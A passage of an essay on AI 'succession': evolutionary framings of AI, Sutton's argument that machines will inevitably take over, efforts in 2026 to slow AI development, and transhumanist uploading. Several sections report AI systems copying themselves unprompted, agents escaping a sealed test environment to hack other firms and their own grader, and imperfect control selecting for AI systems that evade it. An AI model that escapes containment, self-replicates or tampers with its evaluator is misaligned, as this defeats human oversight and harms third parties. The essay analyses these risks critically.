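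In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They are more worried than Boudry that the first will turn into the second. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that farmers could keep control of cattle for thousands of years because the traits they bred for didn't help cattle escape, whereas AI developers are selecting for intelligence, which does help with escape. Imperfect control could make things worse by leaving only the systems that can evade it, as antibiotics can leave only resistant bacteria. An organism also doesn't need to be cleverer than its victim, since the rabies virus has no intelligence and can still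 manipulate a mammal's behaviour.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is a poor comparison, because skill at chess, unlike skill at computer security, doesn't help a program get out of a computer.

Boudry's other example works better. Müller and colleagues think that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that modify themselves, is gradually moving towards being an ecosystem. Boudry points out that the agents reproduce according to their scores on programming tests that people chose. He contrasts the system with Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and parasites of those parasites evolved in Tierra, although nobody had selected for them.

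In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that breeding can fail even while people are in charge. Testers judge complex systems mainly by their behaviour, so they can miss a rare but catastrophic fault. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other machines to do so. They concede that evolution did not produce these abilities. But an AI that can copy itself has overcome one of the main obstacles to going feral. The remaining obstacle is that its copies must also vary and survive. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure whether copies do this, because regulators can't use a general distinction between breeders and ecosystems to decide when to step in.

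For now, AI development is mostly breeding, but AIs are doing a growing share of the work. Estep reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. If AIs designed other AIs, humans would no longer be doing the selecting, but selection wouldn't have to be blind, because AIs might choose changes as deliberately as people do.

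### Sutton's age of design

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains machines by reward, thinks AI is important because it leaves Darwinian evolution behind. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that the universe has had four great stages: dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings.

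Sutton calls plants, animals and people replicators. They can copy themselves without understanding how they work, as parents can have an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. A designer who understands a mind can change it in ways and at speeds that reproduction doesn't allow. Sutton thinks future AIs may not replicate at all, but instead design other AIs, which will design others.

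If he is right, then "evolution" is a comparison and not the mechanism. Dust didn't compete with stars or leave more offspring than they did, and no theory in biology covers the whole sequence. The sequence can still be called evolution in the sense astronomers use for stars, meaning change over time. But then Darwin's theory provides no reason to expect a fifth stage, or to think that the fourth must displace the third. An earlier stage can persist, as stars have. Sutton needs his separate four-part argument that succession is inevitable, because the stages alone don't establish it.

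They don't establish a family relationship either. Sutton says we can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. He is more candid than Moravec, who describes machines as our children, because he acknowledges that biology won't settle the question.

Sutton says we will understand the intelligence we design, but we don't fully understand today's leading systems. Hendrycks notes that AI researchers used to talk about "designing" AIs and now talk about "steering" them, because they train large networks whose inner workings they only partly understand. Sutton could reply that properly designed minds are yet to come, since he thinks today's language models are the wrong approach. But his preferred method, learning from experience, would also produce knowledge that no designer put into the system.

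Design probably doesn't end selection, either. If AIs make many copies of one design and few of another, the calculation about customer-service agents applies to them just as it does to us. Sutton himself imagines an AI that sends out copies of itself to learn things and then absorbs what they bring back, which might contain viruses or hidden goals that take over its mind. Those viruses and goals would be replicators, living among designed beings much as parasites live among us.

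### Whether evolution has a direction

Calling AI the "next" stage of evolution suggests that evolution already had a direction. Many people picture it as a ladder from bacteria through fish and apes to humans, with room for another rung. Boudry and Friederich trace many older predictions about machines to this picture, in which natural selection drives life towards greater complexity and intelligence.

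The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould spent much of his career arguing against the idea that evolution tends towards greater complexity. In *Full House* (1996) he asks readers to imagine a drunk man staggering at random between the wall of a bar and a gutter. The man always ends up in the gutter, although he has no tendency to move towards it, because the wall stops him from going the other way. Life began at a similar limit, since the first organisms were about as simple as an organism can be, and random change could extend the range of organisms only towards greater complexity. The most complex organisms alive at any time therefore became more complex over time, while most organisms remained bacteria.

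This idea can be tested on lineages that start well above the minimum complexity for life, since they can become either simpler or more complex. Gould cites the biologist Daniel McShea, who compared the backbones of ancestors and descendants and found that the backbones had become simpler about as often as more complex. Parasites are familiar examples of lineages that became simpler. Tapeworms, for instance, have lost their guts.

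A successionist can accept all of this and reply that only the maximum matters, and that it has risen and AI would raise it again. That is a fair reply, but random spreading would also raise the maximum, so the rise isn't evidence of a force pushing life upwards. Richard Dawkins made a better case for progress in a review of Gould's book. Predators and prey force each other to improve, so eyes, teeth and running speed can get better for millions of years. But this is improvement at a particular job, and it may leave nobody better off. If cheetahs and gazelles both get faster, the cheetahs don't catch more gazelles and both species spend more energy on running.

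AI is getting more intelligent fairly steadily because people want intelligent machines and pay for them. Explaining this doesn't require a trend in the history of life, and the improvement would stop if people stopped paying, at least while people remain in control.

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave biologists a more careful way to discuss large evolutionary steps. They described a few occasions on which the units of evolution changed. Genes joined into chromosomes. Two ancient microbes merged, and their descendants became the complex cells that make up plants and animals. Single cells formed bodies, and some animals formed colonies like those of ants. In each case, things that had reproduced separately came to reproduce as parts of a whole. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry did not consider this a law of progress, and they saw no theoretical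 reason why lineages in general should become more complex.

Several biologists now think that AI could be involved in another transition. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) starts from a rule that each child receives an AI device with algorithms copied from its parents' devices. Children already inherit their parents' genes, and if they also inherited an AI that affected how well they did in life, natural selection could act on the child and the AI together. Rainey and Michael Hochberg took the idea further in a 2025 opinion piece, which the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) outlines.

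In his 2026 paper, Rainey distinguishes three routes. AI systems that don't reproduce could change the conditions under which people do. AIs that reproduce on their own could form partnerships with people, as separate species sometimes do. Or families could pass AI down from parent to child until each depended on the other. Only the last two would produce a new evolutionary individual, because in the first no human–AI combination has offspring. Rainey also imagines a business whose routines and knowledge sit in an AI that can be copied to a new site, where it recruits new staff. The business would then have something like offspring, and competition would favour employees who did what the AI expected.

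When microbes merged to form complex cells, one became the source of the nucleus, which controls the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having come first and created AI would not protect them.

Szathmáry, the biologist who helped to coin the phrase "major transition", uses it as a warning, unlike the successionists who favor it. He fears a transition in which evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans". If AI simply replaced us, nothing would have merged, so it is hard to see why this should count as a major transition in the strict sense. It would be closer to an invasive species wiping out a native one.

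Rainey's paper also contains an unpleasant alternative to Moravec's idea of machines as humanity's children. Tasmanian devils suffer from a facial cancer that began in the cells of one animal and now spreads from devil to devil. Natural selection acts on the tumour as a separate lineage. It is descended from a devil and can outlive its hosts, but nobody would call it the next stage in the evolution of devils.

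Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement begun in 2022, looks for a direction in physics instead. Its members want to speed up AI and technology generally. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, first wrote under the name Beff Jezos. He draws on the physicist Jeremy England's argument that matter with an outside source of energy can, under some conditions, organise itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of that energy. Living things do this well, and industrial civilisations do it on a much larger scale. In their founding notes, Verdon and his fellow writers conclude that the universe favours larger and more intelligent civilisations, and that we should follow its "will". They feel no particular loyalty to biological life.

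The physics doesn't support this conclusion. The second law of thermodynamics implies that the total entropy, or disorder, of an isolated system doesn't decrease, but not that entropy must increase as fast as possible or that intelligence must increase. A forest fire releases energy much faster than the forest did. England's results concern particular kinds of physical system, and applying them to the future of civilisation requires many extra assumptions. Even if the universe did favour whatever used the most energy, mindless factories that copied themselves across the galaxy would do just as well as the civilisation of brilliant machines that most people who find e/acc inspiring presumably have in mind.

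### From "next" to "better"

Some people think that if machines are the next step in evolution, we should welcome them. Hendrycks cites the physicist Max Tegmark's account of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who saw digital life as the "natural and desirable next step in the cosmic evolution". Sutton, in *The future of AI*, calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and concludes that we should embrace it with courage and pride. Hendrycks thinks that people who argue this way confuse evolution with progress and goodness.

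In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume observed that writers on morality would describe how things are and then suddenly start saying what ought to be, without explaining how they got from one to the other. Even a complete description of the world does not logically imply a conclusion about what is good unless one of the premises is already about what is good. "AI comes after humans" describes an order of events, so concluding that AI would be better than humans requires another premise, such as "later stages are better", which is the claim a critic would deny.

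T. H. Huxley, who publicly defended Darwin, thought this added premise was false. In his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, he blamed some of the confusion on the word "fittest", which sounds like "best". He noted that if the northern hemisphere cooled, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic algae that turn snow red. He also argued that a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. Huxley concluded that societies improve ethically by fighting the "cosmic process", not by imitating it. In his introduction to the published lecture, he compared civilisation to a garden, which exists only because a gardener keeps out the weeds that would otherwise take over.

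Hendrycks makes much the same point about machines, and adds that unrestrained evolution might be bad for them too. Selection could produce a world of AIs in permanent conflict, each using its resources to defend itself against the others. Someone who cares about the successors' welfare therefore has a reason to want less natural selection.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore criticized a different view, which some followers of Herbert Spencer seemed to hold, that "more evolved" is part of what "better" means. Moore replied that one can always sensibly ask, "This is more evolved, but is it good?", and that a person who answers no hasn't misunderstood the words. If "good" meant "more evolved", the question would be like asking whether a bachelor is married. Moore's argument shows that the two expressions differ in meaning, but goodness could still turn out to be some natural property,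 just as water turned out to be H₂O even though people could once sensibly ask whether it was.

The best defense of evolutionary ethics improves on Spencer's by supplying the premise Hume asked for, that consciousness, love, knowledge and moral concern are good. Most people already believe this. Evolution produced all of these on a planet that once had only microbes, and later stages contain far more of them than earlier ones. On this view, it would have been wrong to stop the process at fish. The record gives some evidence that the next stage will be better, although it isn't better by definition, and we may be just as wrong to want the process to stop with us.

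This reply commits no logical fallacy, and it should make people less confident that humans are the best that could ever exist. But the evidence for it is weaker than it seems, because evolution also produced tapeworms and the contagious tumours of Tasmanian devils, and we who judge it are among its luckier results. The good things on the list also had particular causes. Love probably owes a lot to the helplessness of mammals' young, and moral concern to life in groups whose members needed one another. An AI that spreads because businesses renew its contract has a very different history, which might or might not produce something as valuable. And to say that evolution has produced good things, the defender needs a standard of goodness that doesn't come from evolution. The defender can apply that standard directly to the machines, so their place in the evolutionary sequence matters much less.

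## Whether succession is inevitable

Sutton's stages of the universe give no reason to think that machines must take over, but he has a separate argument meant to show exactly that. He laid it out for Patel in September 2025, and it has four premises:

- No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
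- They won't stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, but he means succession to AI "or to AI-enabled, augmented humans". Including augmented humans makes the conclusion much weaker than it first sounds, because it would hold even if people enhanced their own brains and stayed in charge. Showing that humanity's replacement is inevitable requires a further argument.

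Even this weaker conclusion is hard to call "inevitable". Someone who gave each of the four premises a 90 per cent chance and treated them as independent should put the chance that all are true at only about 66 per cent (0.9⁴). The real figure would be somewhat higher because the premises support one another. For example, a humanity that can't agree on anything is also less likely to stop developing AI at the human level.

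### Reaching the human level and passing it

Sutton's premise is that researchers will understand intelligence, but his argument only requires them to build it, and companies have got a long way with systems they partly understand. Sutton would not count today's language models as progress towards his premise. He told Patel that they mimic people and have no real goals, whereas an intelligent system learns from the consequences of what it does. When Patel brought up the models' gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton answered that mathematics is different. A machine can find a proof by working through the consequences of its assumptions, he said, but has to learn from experience how the physical world behaves. The mathematical proofs of 2026 therefore might not change his mind about language models, but they do make it more likely that somebody will reach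 general human-level ability, by his method or another.

There is also no obvious reason for progress to stop at the human level. Patel points out that the program AlphaGo was already better than any human at the board game Go, and a later program, AlphaZero, could beat AlphaGo every time. Machines also reach the human level at different times for different skills. By the time a system matches people at its weakest skill, it will be far ahead of them at others, so developers may never be able to stop at "human level".

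Stopping would take a deliberate decision at some earlier point. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes a 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates. The signatures show that many people would like to stop, but not that they could make everyone else stop.

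### Whether intelligence brings power

Among humans, intelligence and power are only loosely related. Few heads of government are the cleverest people in their countries, and the physicists who built the first atomic bombs didn't get to decide where to drop them. Power also comes from offices, property, weapons, allies and other people's willingness to obey. Later in the interview, Sutton says that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs or the nation states. It is hard to argue that the few who do have influence got it by being the most intelligent.

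An extremely intelligent machine could also serve someone else's goals. Sutton likes John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, which doesn't specify whose goals they are. If a system is brilliant at achieving its owner's goals, the owner gains the resources and power. That might be terrible for everyone else, but a human would still be in charge.

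Sutton's defenders can reply that these examples involve small differences in ability. The cleverest person alive is only somewhat cleverer than her neighbours, and enough of them can outvote or overpower her. The gaps between species are larger. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet whether wild chimpanzees survive depends largely on what people do with their forests. This comparison makes the example of the physicists much less reassuring, though it is imperfect because chimpanzees didn't design us, choose what we would want or keep a switch to turn us off.

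Some of the people building these systems take the reply seriously. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their reason, quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), is that something vastly beyond our understanding may be beyond our control even if it is perfectly aligned, meaning that its goals are the ones we intended.

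Machines could also gain power without wanting it. If managers approve whatever an AI recommends because they can't follow its reasoning and its advice is usually profitable, they no longer make the decisions, though they keep their titles. Hendrycks argues that competition would push companies in this direction.

OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 its agents broke out of a sealed test system, got onto the internet and hacked at least two other firms, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers the incident a serious warning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents,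 no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

This is some evidence for Sutton's premise, though breaking into a company's computers is a long way from running a country. The premise seems plausible when the gap in intelligence is very large and people do little to prevent the machines from gaining power. Whether people will prevent it depends mostly on how well they can cooperate.

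### Whether people can slow down together

Sutton is right that no government speaks for humanity. But his argument also requires people to remain too divided to act for as long as they still have a choice, which could be decades, and he gives no reason to expect this. People have also restricted technologies without a world government. Every member of the United Nations ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI is a harder case, because those chemicals had substitutes and nobody expected them to provide a military advantage.

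People often say AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. A lab that races alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. Whatever the other lab does, racing scores one point more than slowing down, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. A law that fined a lab 2 points for racing would make slowing down the better choice, because racing alone would then score 2 and racing together −1.

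The labs may be in a slightly better position than this. If racing alone is also dangerous for the racer, so that a lab racing alone scores 2 instead of 4, each lab does best by slowing down as long as the other does. The labs would then not need a fine, but each would need to be sure that the other had slowed down, which makes inspection very valuable.

Much of what people in the industry asked for in 2026 would help with one of these problems. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signers disagree among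 themselves and that they asked only for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause.

Amodei, who signed the statement, went further in September. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. But he argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every leading lab, coordinating limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

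Governments have done much less. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. It would also limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI, by making them wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. In the meantime, Anthropic would try a 14-day wait by itself.

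Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this wildly inadequate. He had already compared the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first plan to slowing down to 50. After reading the second essay, he thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He supposes, optimistically, that the most dangerous stretch will take six more generations of models. If that is roughly right, the 14-day waits in Anthropic's experiment would add twelve weeks at most. The 60-to-90-day waits in Amodei's proposed law would add about 12 to 18 months, which could be a useful delay and is close to the year or two he said he wanted.

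Other critics object to Amodei's role. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous and denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable, but doesn't think the industry should be allowed to police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the November plan "regulatory capture" because only big companies can afford to follow the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead its rivals towards better safety practices makes them race harder towards superintelligence. These are good reasons to want somebody other than Anthropic to write the rules, but they don't show that nobody can write them.

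China is a more serious difficulty, because an American law can't bind Chinese companies. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* reports Trump's warning that tighter safety rules could hand China an edge. The two governments have begun to talk, and the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed. In the United States, Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks this could revive legislation that has largely stalled.

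All this is weak evidence against Sutton. Rivals have agreed in public with surprising speed, and Amodei reports that Anthropic recently delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. But few of these promises are binding, and most of the proposals would change only how fast machines improve. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so even if Congress passed everything he wants, succession could still come after a delay of a year or so. Altman and Brockman come closer to rejecting Sutton's conclusion, because they want to limit the gap between machines and people. But they expect the limits to move as the technology develops, and Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, regards their proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

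People's ability to coordinate also depends partly on whether they think they can. If the staff of each lab believe that nobody can stop the other labs, they have little reason to slow down. By carrying on, they help make the belief true, so it matters why people hold it.

### Why belief in inevitability might spread

Jan Kulveit's October 2025 essay, introduced in the opening section, explains the belief in a way that doesn't depend on its being true. Kulveit treats ideas as things that people copy from one another, and asks which ones get copied most. The explanation draws on a theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. Clashing beliefs also produce a kind of error, which people feel as discomfort. When many people share the same discomfort, an idea that relieves it can spread quickly. Nobody has to design the idea, because people keep recombining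 old ideas and repeating the versions that feel right.

Kulveit argues that several things make people uncomfortable about AI, besides its builders' wish to think well of themselves. It is sad to imagine machines doing everything we are proud of, and dreadful to think about extinction. People also like to be on the winning side, and they have learned from a few centuries of experience that new technology usually makes life better.

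A belief that succession is inevitable and good deals with all of these at once. It implies that AI builders are helping along something that would have happened anyway, so nobody needs to feel guilty about it. The belief draws on old and common ideas, such as contempt for human failings and the claim to know where history is going, which Kulveit says nearly every genocidal ideology has made. Chatbots may now spread some of these ideas, because a chatbot that persuades its users that it is conscious, or that humans and AI share a grand destiny, can get them to protect and promote it.

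None of this refutes Sutton, because a belief can be both comforting and true, and an argument can be sound even if people accept it for bad motives. It is also easy to explain the other side's beliefs this way, by saying that people believe AI will kill everyone because it makes them feel that they know a terrible secret. Some successionists may also never have felt the distress that the belief is supposed to relieve.

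Kulveit answered such criticism by pointing out that successionism doesn't help anyone predict events or solve practical problems, so its usefulness can't explain why it spreads. Ethics and long-range forecasting are also so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position. This is a fair reason to distrust grand claims about the value of succession, but it applies less well to Sutton's four premises, which are fairly ordinary claims that people can check against evidence.

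The theory also can't be used to predict who will become a successionist. Kulveit says that people in AI more often relieve the tension in other ways, such as by deciding that the risk is low or that it is better if the good guys build the technology first. The theory is most useful as a warning to anyone who works in AI and is relieved to hear that succession is inevitable.

### Which change, and who agrees to it

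Patel accepted all four of Sutton's premises and his conclusion, then asked what kind of succession it would be. Everyone dies eventually, but people still care a great deal whether they die at 30 or at 90. Similarly, someone could be certain that machines will take over and still work hard to influence when that happens and what the machines are like.

When Sutton suggested that AI might follow humans as *Homo sapiens* followed the Neanderthals, Patel replied that kinship wouldn't settle whether we should worry about our successors. Nazis were human, and if we expected the next generation to be Nazis, we would be very worried about handing them power. Sutton said he was open to change because he thinks the world is in a pretty bad state. Patel pointed out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes. A Russian fed up with the tsar would still have been wise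 to ask what would replace him.

Sutton answered that people should be modest about controlling the future. He thinks it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, because other people want something else and the result is conflict. He would rather people concentrated on their own lives and families. His objection has some merit, but it also applies to anyone who builds a superintelligence. A company that does so imposes a future on billions of people who may want a different one, and does it much more effectively than someone who only has opinions about the distant future.

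Patel suggested a middle course, based on how people raise children. Sensible parents try to make their son honest and unwilling to do harm, but they don't decide that he will be president. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel thought not, and said that this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education. Sutton then added that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", a condition he called very important.

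The condition that succession be voluntary is hard to combine with the rest of Sutton's argument. If succession will happen whatever people choose, it isn't voluntary for those who would refuse it. Sutton thinks succession is inevitable partly because of his first premise, that nobody can decide on behalf of humanity, but this would also mean that nobody can consent on its behalf. Kulveit thinks most people want their children to inherit the future, so in practice succession would mostly have to come about by force or trickery.

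Sutton could say that the choice belongs to individuals, who would each decide whether to use AI, trust it or merge with it, and that succession would be the sum of those decisions. This argument works fairly well for self-augmentation, since a person can accept or refuse a brain implant without deciding for anyone else, at least until those who refuse can no longer compete. But a transfer of power to machines would also subject the people who refused it to the machines' rule, so the argument works badly there.

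## Transhumanism and transcending the human condition

Transhumanists usually make their case to individuals. They want living people to have the option of becoming more than human, and they mostly expect the fate of the species to follow from those people's choices. Moravec and Minsky presented this option while also predicting that machines would take over. Anyone considering it has reason to ask how much of what they described could be available to people alive today.

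### The limits transhumanists want to escape

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, gave the standard account of transhumanism in his essay "Transhumanist Values". People age and die within about a century, we can think about only a few things at once, our senses pick up a small part of what is there, and our moods and self-control depend on a brain chemistry we didn't choose. Bostrom thinks human lives occupy a small part of the space of possible lives. Just as chimpanzees can't understand human ambitions or philosophy, we may be unable to understand how good life could be outside that part. His central value is the chance to explore that space, provided the world stays safe and everyone has access to the technology.

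Bostrom uses a theory from the philosopher David Lewis to argue that people can value a life they can't imagine. On this theory, roughly, something is good for you if you would want to want it after getting to know it perfectly and thinking about it clearly. Some posthuman goods could therefore already be among your values, although you have never experienced them. But you might need a posthuman brain to get to know them, and having one could change how you judge them. This problem matters most for inherited motives. A person who has edited out jealousy or restlessness will probably approve of the result, but so would a person who had added a love of counting bricks, so their approval doesn't show that the change was good.

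Bostrom (2013), in *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up*, distinguishes the claim that some posthuman lives would be very good from the claim that it could be very good for us to become posthuman. The second claim is harder to defend, because a good posthuman life benefits you only if you are the one living it. Bostrom considers doubts about whether the posthuman would still be you, and about abandoning your commitments and way of life.

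The inventor Ray Kurzweil has done much to popularise these hopes. In *celebrating*, a set of essays for the fifteenth anniversary of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2020) expects people to merge with their machines. Robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and add artificial intelligence in billions of places, giving us a million times as many connections as we have now. He doesn't think this would make us less human, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that we will exemplify "all the things that we value in humans to a greater degree".

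Kurzweil also expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which each passing year adds at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy. In 2024 he said that diligent people would reach it by 2029. But in 2009 he had claimed that technology could restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024, which did not happen.

People would still die even if ageing were completely stopped. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports Kurzweil's claim that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born. Suppose nobody aged, but accidents and violence killed one person in a thousand each year. Only about 37 per cent would survive for a thousand years (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). To do much better, people would need backups, and a backup would help someone only if the person restored from it were the same person.

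### Who makes the crossing

Doctors could enhance living people with drugs, gene therapy or implants. Engineers could upload people's minds to computers, or build separate machines and leave people unchanged. Only enhancement and uploading could let an existing person transcend the human condition. Minsky blurred this distinction by calling robots our children.

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) presents uploading as a way for people to keep up with superintelligent machines, which he was sure would otherwise exclude us from "all the really interesting developments". One of his methods begins as an enhancement. Surgeons cut the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain and connect the ends to a computer. The computer passes messages between the halves, learns to think as they do and starts adding messages of its own. As the brain dies of old age, the computer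 takes over its work, until the person's mind "finds itself in the computer".

Moravec thinks a person would survive uploading because a person is a pattern, the process going on in a head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly". He contrasts this view with "body identity", the view that a person lasts only as long as the body does. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water molecules change constantly, but the pattern can last for years. Kurzweil exaggerates how completely the body replaces itself, since most neurons keep the same DNA for life, but people clearly survive the loss of a great many atoms. Whether they could survive uploading depends on the method.

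### Replacing the brain a little at a time

In Moravec's best-known version, you lie awake in an operating room while a robot surgeon studies a clump of about 100 of your neurons. The surgeon writes a program that behaves like the clump and gives you a button that switches between the two. When you press it and notice no difference, the surgeon removes the neurons and moves on to the next clump. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at one clump a second the operation would last 27 years, though a surgeon with enough hands could work on many clumps at once.

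One worry about replacing a brain part by part is that the finished machine would have no experiences. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) argues that consciousness would probably stay. He assumes that every new part does exactly what the old part did, so you go on behaving normally and insisting that you are conscious. If your consciousness vanished suddenly, the replacement of one tiny part would have eliminated all of it. If it faded gradually, you would at some point have lost half your experiences without noticing that anything was wrong. Chalmers finds both possibilities very hard to believe.

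This is a good argument, but it won't convince someone who thinks that consciousness depends on living tissue. By assumption, the patient would say that everything was fine whatever had happened to their experiences, so what they say isn't evidence that those experiences survived. The argument also depends on a computer being able to simulate everything that neurons do.

Chalmers then asks whether the conscious machine would be the same person. In his example, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. Dave surely survives the first month. If he survives every later step, the machine at the end is Dave. Anyone who denies that the machine is Dave has to pick a month in which he dies, or say that he dies by degrees. Chalmers is "reasonably confident" that gradual uploading is a form of survival.

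In *Future Minds*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2008) uses nearly the same series against the pattern view. She compares the final machine to a duplicate that scientists have built from scratch on another planet, which she thinks is obviously not you. She argues that you still exist after the first 1 per cent, so there must be some critical percentage at which a replica takes your place. No percentage seems a sensible candidate, so she concludes that something is deeply wrong with the view.

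The doubtful step in the argument is the comparison between gradual replacement and duplication. A ship whose crew replaces one plank at a time can remain the same ship, while a second ship built to the same plans is a copy. The lack of a sharp border is also common. Heaps of sand exist even though nobody can say which grain's removal turns a heap into something less. If any kind of uploading lets a person survive, gradual replacement does.

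### A copy made while the original lives

The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans and destroys a traveller's body on Earth, then sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds a perfect replica. In what *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters* calls the Branch-Line Case, a new scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, and he will die within days. Over an intercom, the replica promises to love the man's wife, look after his children and finish his book, but this consoles him only a little.

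Moravec would tell the man that he has less to fear than he thinks. A message printed thousands of times is still one message, and it survives until the last copy is gone. Likewise, killing either copy of the man immediately would not end a person. After a year apart, though, the two would be different people, and killing either one would be murder.

Kurzweil doesn't go this far, although he also thinks of people as patterns. He points out that someone could copy him in his sleep without his knowing. If someone told him the next morning that they no longer needed his old body, he "may beg to differ". He then argues that gradual replacement would also leave a new Kurzweil and no old one, so it must be the end of him too. Since nature is already replacing his body, he wonders whether he is constantly turning into somebody else. He leaves the puzzle unsolved, so it is unclear whether his methods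 would let anyone live forever.

The possibility that the original survives copying also casts doubt on uploading that destroys the brain. Schneider argues that if the copy isn't you while you are alive, it can't become you just because somebody kills you, since whether one creature is you doesn't depend on whether another has died. In The Humanist's *Mind & Self in the Transhumanist Age*, she says that even if a brain runs a program, the person is one particular run of the program, not the program itself.

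Philosophers who hold a "closest continuer" theory reply that you survive as whatever later being is most closely related to you. That being is your living body if it still exists, and otherwise the upload. This settles which one is you, but it also means that an upload could become you just because your original body died of a heart attack in another building.

Parfit's more radical reply is that identity is not what matters. *The Unimportance of Identity* begins its argument with real patients who have survived losing the use of half their brain. If surgeons moved your one good half into a new body, you would survive. If both halves were good and surgeons moved each into a different body, the two people who woke up couldn't both be you, because they would be two people, and nothing would make one of them you rather than the other. Yet each would be related to you exactly as the survivor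 was in the first case. If that relation gave you everything worth having then, it is hard to see how a second successful transplant could make the outcome a disaster.

Parfit therefore thinks what matters is that someone will be psychologically continuous with you, sharing your memories, intentions and character, or will have enough of your brain. Whether we call that person "you" is a question about words. He concludes that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, which implies that ordinary survival amounts to less than most of us thought. The dividing brain is a more persuasive case than the scanner, since both survivors keep living tissue from the original.

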